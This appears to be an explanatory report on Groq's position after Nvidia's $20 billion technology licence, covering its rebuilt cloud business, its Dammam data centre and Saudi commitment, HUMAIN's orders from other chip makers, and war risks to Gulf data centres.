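On 24 December 2025, two months after Aramco agreed in outline to buy a stake in HUMAIN, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Such a licence normally lets the owner keep using the technology and license it to others. Ross would move to Nvidia with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other employees to develop the technology there. Groq would stay independent and keep running GroqCloud, and its finance chief, Simon Edwards, would become chief executive.

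Groq did not disclose a price. Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, in *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*, put it at about $20 billion, citing a person involved, but could not establish whether that included later payments. The Decoder reported that Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had led Groq's September funding round, confirmed $20 billion in cash. Nvidia did not confirm the amount. Davis was in a good position to know, so the figure is probably about right. It is nearly three times the $6.9 billion investors had valued all of Groq at three months earlier.

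Nvidia did not buy Groq, so Groq kept its data centres, its customer contracts and any remaining obligations to Saudi Arabia. Nvidia is not known to have taken on any of those obligations.

### Groq's position before the deal

*We Almost Didn't Do It* (Liu, 2026), a Forbes article, gives Ross's account of how the deal came about. Late in 2025, Ross asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for permission to buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and argued that the two companies' chips would work well together. Huang called back three days later with a different proposal, and the companies announced the licence three weeks after that.

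Two people told Liu that Groq's annual revenue was close to $100 million around the time of the deal, far below even the reduced forecast of $500 million. Its second-generation chip was also late. Ross said that the company had been doing "okay" and hitting some of its targets, but would not discuss revenue for 2025. If the $100 million figure is right, Groq earned at most about 7% of the Saudi commitment that year, even if it had no other customers.

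Liu also obtained the fullest description yet of the Saudi arrangement, from three former employees. They said Groq would sell its chips to Aramco Digital at a low price, Aramco would pay for the data centre, and the two would share the revenue from the computing. This makes it more likely that Aramco owned the LPUs at Dammam. It would also explain why Groq earned so little early on, since much of its income would arrive only as customers used the machines.

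A former employee told Liu that the $1.5 billion was the combined value of the building, the chips and the computing the chips would produce over an unspecified period. Ross had said on a 2025 podcast that Groq had not raised the $1.5 billion, adding, "That's revenue". The two versions are hard to reconcile. If the employee was right, much of the money would have gone to builders, and some would have come from customers who had not yet signed up. The total would also count the chips twice, at their purchase price and again through the computing they produce. Groq's low revenue fits the employee's version better, although construction delays alone could have kept revenue down. Only one person gave this explanation of the total, so it is less certain than the account of revenue sharing.

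### From chip designer to cloud operator

Groq's owners rebuilt the company as a cloud business, although former employees had expected in February 2026 that they would sell what was left of it. Dina (2026), in *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*, described Groq as left with its data centres and software after Nvidia had paid out its investors. In June, Groq (2026) announced $650 million in new money from Disruptive, the investment firm Infinitum and existing shareholders who reinvested. It also had another new chief executive, Adam Winter.

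On 17 August, Groq (2026) announced a further $350 million in funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its valuation the previous September. The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* reported that Nvidia had joined the round, but Groq said only that Nvidia's participation was planned.

Groq had 13 data centres at the time of both announcements. In August it put their total capacity at 54 megawatts and expected to exceed 200 in 2027. *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (Deutscher, 2026) gave the current capacity as 57 megawatts, but Groq's own figure is safer to use. Ross had counted 13 sites in September 2025, before Groq opened its first in the Asia-Pacific region, so the company may since have closed or merged one elsewhere.

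Groq plans to fill its existing sites with LPX, the rack system that Nvidia announced in March 2026. Each rack holds 256 Groq 3 LPUs, a new chip based on the licensed technology. Nvidia designed the racks to work beside its Rubin GPUs, and the two kinds of chip divide the work of running a language model.

A language model passes each token through a long series of layers, most of which have two parts. The first part, attention, uses a stored record of the conversation so far, and the storage needed grows with every conversation, so it suits the GPU's large memory. The other part, the feed-forward network, applies the model's fixed parameters, which suits the LPU's fast on-chip memory. Nvidia's Dynamo software assigns each part to the right type of chip. The combination eases the LPU's main weakness, its small memory, because the GPUs store the conversation records.

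Nvidia told Forbes in March that the new chips were in "full production" and that deliveries would start in the summer. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, reported the same milestone on 24 August. The March statement may have referred to the chips and the August one to the complete racks. In either case, GroqCloud must still have been running mostly on the older LPUs when Groq announced its August funding.

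Groq did not mention Dammam or the $1.5 billion in either funding announcement, though it listed the Middle East as one of its regions. It named no data centres at all, so the absence of Dammam means little. The missing $1.5 billion is more significant, because a company raising $1 billion to expand would have good reason to mention a customer committed to spending more than that, if it still expected the money.

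### What Dammam depends on

Groq now buys its newest chips from Nvidia and has not announced any of its own. The licence probably leaves it free to make more of the old LPUs, but it has lost many of the people who designed them, and the old chips would have to compete with LPX. Any large expansion of Dammam would therefore most likely use LPX. Such an expansion would also let the site train models. Deutscher noted that the Groq 3 LPU cannot do this but the Rubin GPUs beside it can, whereas the original Dammam cluster was limited to inference.

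In March 2026 Ross told Forbes that Groq was still supporting its Saudi customers. It is not publicly known whether anyone still makes the first-generation LPU, or how many spares Groq holds. If Groq replaces the old LPUs at its other sites with LPX, it could send some of the old ones to Dammam as spare parts.

Software may be the harder problem. The Decoder's *Speed, supply chains, and strategy converge in Nvidia's $20 billion quasi-acquisition* pointed out that the compiler, the program that schedules the LPU's operations, relies on exact information about how the hardware will behave. Each new kind of model may need new compiler work. Without it, Dammam could keep running its current models but would become less useful as customers moved to newer ones.

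Liu reported that Nvidia hired most of Groq's staff. In June, Groq said it believed it had the only engineering team experienced in operating LPUs at scale. Both statements can be true, because running a data centre takes different skills from designing a chip or writing a compiler. Dammam's daily operation was therefore probably safer than its long-term software support. It is unclear what became of Groq's regional office in Riyadh. Middle East AI News reported in February 2025 that Fahad AlTurief would run it, but Groq did not mention it in the 2026 funding announcements.

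It is unclear which companies the contract now binds. Groq called itself Groq, Inc. in June 2026 and Groq LLC in August. It may simply have changed its legal form, in which case it would normally have kept its contracts. Or its owners may have moved the business into a new company, which might have required the Saudi side's consent. Groq called the August investment a Series A, the usual name for a young company's first large round, which is some evidence that the company is new. But it also counted the June money as funding for the same business. On the Saudi side, Aramco may have passed the contract to HUMAIN along with its other AI assets.

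Groq's export licences from early 2025 covered shipments of the original LPU to Dammam. LPX is a different and more powerful product, used with GPUs that also fall under US controls, so sending it there would almost certainly require new approval. If Groq LLC is a new company, it may also have needed permission to take over the old licences. The political climate had improved by then. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Fortune, 2025).

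**Money.** Nvidia's $20 billion went largely to Groq's shareholders and departing staff. Liu estimated that Ross alone would receive about $950 million in cash after tax. The rebuilt company had to raise its own funds, and the $1 billion it found in 2026 is unlikely to cover its plans. HUMAIN's agreement with AMD gives a rough price for computing capacity, $10 billion for 500 megawatts, or $20 million per megawatt. Groq wants to add at least 146 megawatts:

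146 × $20 million ≈ $2.9 billion

That is almost three times what Groq raised. Groq may pay less because it already has some of the buildings, but it will probably need loans or partners to pay for equipment. Saudi Arabia could still be a partner, and its money would matter more to Groq now than before the deal. There is no public sign that the two sides have renewed, reduced or cancelled the commitment.

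### Did Saudi Arabia lose an alternative to Nvidia?

When Aramco Digital chose Groq in 2024, it gained a source of AI chips outside Nvidia's control. After December 2025, Groq depended on Nvidia for its newest hardware and expected Nvidia to become a shareholder, which left customers with one fewer alternative when bargaining with Nvidia. The Next Web called the new Groq a "friendly, dependent supplier" from Nvidia's point of view. The Decoder listed removing a competitor among Nvidia's likely motives, and noted that both Groq and its rival Cerebras had projects in the Middle East.

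On the other hand, the independent Groq had been struggling, and Nvidia has far more money to develop the LPU and far more influence with chip factories. Ross told Forbes that the new chip was not a pilot and that Nvidia would make it at "Nvidia-scale". Saudi Arabia might get better chips, and get them sooner, than if Groq had continued alone.

Groq was also becoming less independent of Nvidia before the deal. If Huang had agreed to sell Ross 100,000 GPUs, much of Groq's future capacity would have run on Nvidia hardware anyway. Saudi Arabia had less need for an alternative to Nvidia by then, because the US government had begun to approve large shipments of Nvidia's chips.

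The loss was therefore smaller than it first appears. The promised gain is less certain, because Saudi Arabia benefits from LPX only if somebody installs it there or lets Saudi customers use it from abroad. LPX also makes a buyer more dependent on Nvidia, since it works alongside Nvidia's GPUs, whereas the original LPUs needed no GPUs.

### HUMAIN's orders from other chip makers

HUMAIN had already turned to other suppliers on a much larger scale. The table compares its main plans with the 7.4 megawatts drawn by the first 19,000 LPUs at Dammam.

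| Supplier | Announced | Plan | Power relative to the first Dammam cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | May 2025 | 500 megawatts over five years | About 68 times |
| Qualcomm | October 2025 | 200 megawatts, starting in 2026 | About 27 times |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | About 250 times |
| AMD | August 2026 | Up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 | About 34 times |
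| Nvidia | October 2026 | Up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs | About 11 times |

The rows may overlap, so they should not be added. HUMAIN (2025) gave the November order as a number of GPUs. Its power figure in the table is based on about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the ratio in the October 2026 plan.

HUMAIN's Nvidia plans grew quickly. In May 2025 it planned to deploy several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, and it later raised the number to 600,000, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. On the day HUMAIN announced the larger number, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data centre with HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that the data centre would also rely on Nvidia chips.

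Most of these figures are upper limits or intentions. AMD's systems are the clearest example of equipment being delivered. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 31 August that the first systems were running in the kingdom and serving customers. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) gave the partners' target as up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

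Three of the five plans came before Nvidia's deal with Groq, so the deal cannot have caused them. Saudi demand was already spreading to bigger suppliers while Groq was struggling to deliver. The Qualcomm agreement competed most directly with Groq, because Qualcomm designed the chips for inference and, according to Semafor, chose HUMAIN as its first customer. Some of the other orders serve different needs, including training, and would not have gone to Groq.

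By September 2026 Groq had also become less prominent among HUMAIN's partners. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) listed eight partners, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business, but not Groq, though the list was not meant to be complete.

HUMAIN's latest order could bring the successors of Groq's chips into its data centres without Groq's help. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), the second stage, in 2027, will use Vera Rubin systems, which LPX is meant to accompany. HUMAIN could buy LPX racks directly from Nvidia, though it is not known to have ordered any. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts were for an American customer, which it did not name.

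### The site in 2026

Dammam was probably still part of GroqCloud in August 2026. An undated answer on Groq's community forum, which was online in March, lists data centres in the United States, Canada, Saudi Arabia, Finland and Australia. Saudi Arabia is the only Middle Eastern country on the list, so Groq most likely meant Dammam when it mentioned the Middle East in its June and August announcements. No public statement from the autumn confirms that the site was still running.

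The number of LPUs there is also unknown. The last published figure is still 19,000, from early 2025. But Groq's total capacity rules out the expansion to 200,000 chips that Ross once suggested. At 388 watts each, 54 megawatts would power

54,000,000 ÷ 388 ≈ 139,000 LPUs

across all 13 data centres. This assumes that Groq includes Dammam in its total, as it presumably does with a site it operates. The local figures point the same way. Data Center Post estimates the capacity of the whole Dammam and Khobar area at 60 to 70 megawatts, and 200,000 LPUs would need about 78. A smaller expansion, even to several times the original size, would fit within both limits.

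Groq has not published a list of the sites that will receive LPX. Dammam is a candidate because Groq plans to refit existing data centres, but if Aramco or HUMAIN owns the hardware there, the owner might have to agree.

HUMAIN has been building its own data centre in Dammam, so a report of new capacity in the city could easily refer to that site instead of Groq's. Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) gave the HUMAIN site's planned initial capacity as up to 100 megawatts, more than 13 times the power of the original Groq cluster, with opening due in the second quarter of 2026.

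The war between Iran and the US and Israel put both sites at risk. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes Iranian drone and missile strikes on three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud companies usually move customers' work to another site when one fails, but this failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Egypt Independent reported that by the summer Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, and that Iran had hit an Amazon site in Bahrain for a second time.

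Bahrain lies across a causeway from Khobar, Dammam's neighbour. There is no known report of damage to the Groq site. A long outage would probably have attracted attention, but a short one might not have. Groq has no other known data centre in the Gulf. If Dammam failed, Groq could move most customers' work to Finland or elsewhere, though responses would be slower. It could not do this for organisations that must keep their data in Saudi Arabia.

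The war may also have made investors more cautious about expanding there. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, described Gulf governments asking whether their alignment with Washington had made them targets. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argued that the strikes had not ended the region's ambitions. HUMAIN's new plans with AMD and Nvidia, announced months after the first attacks, support Soliman's view. They also make it unlikely that the war alone explains the lack of news about Groq's expansion.
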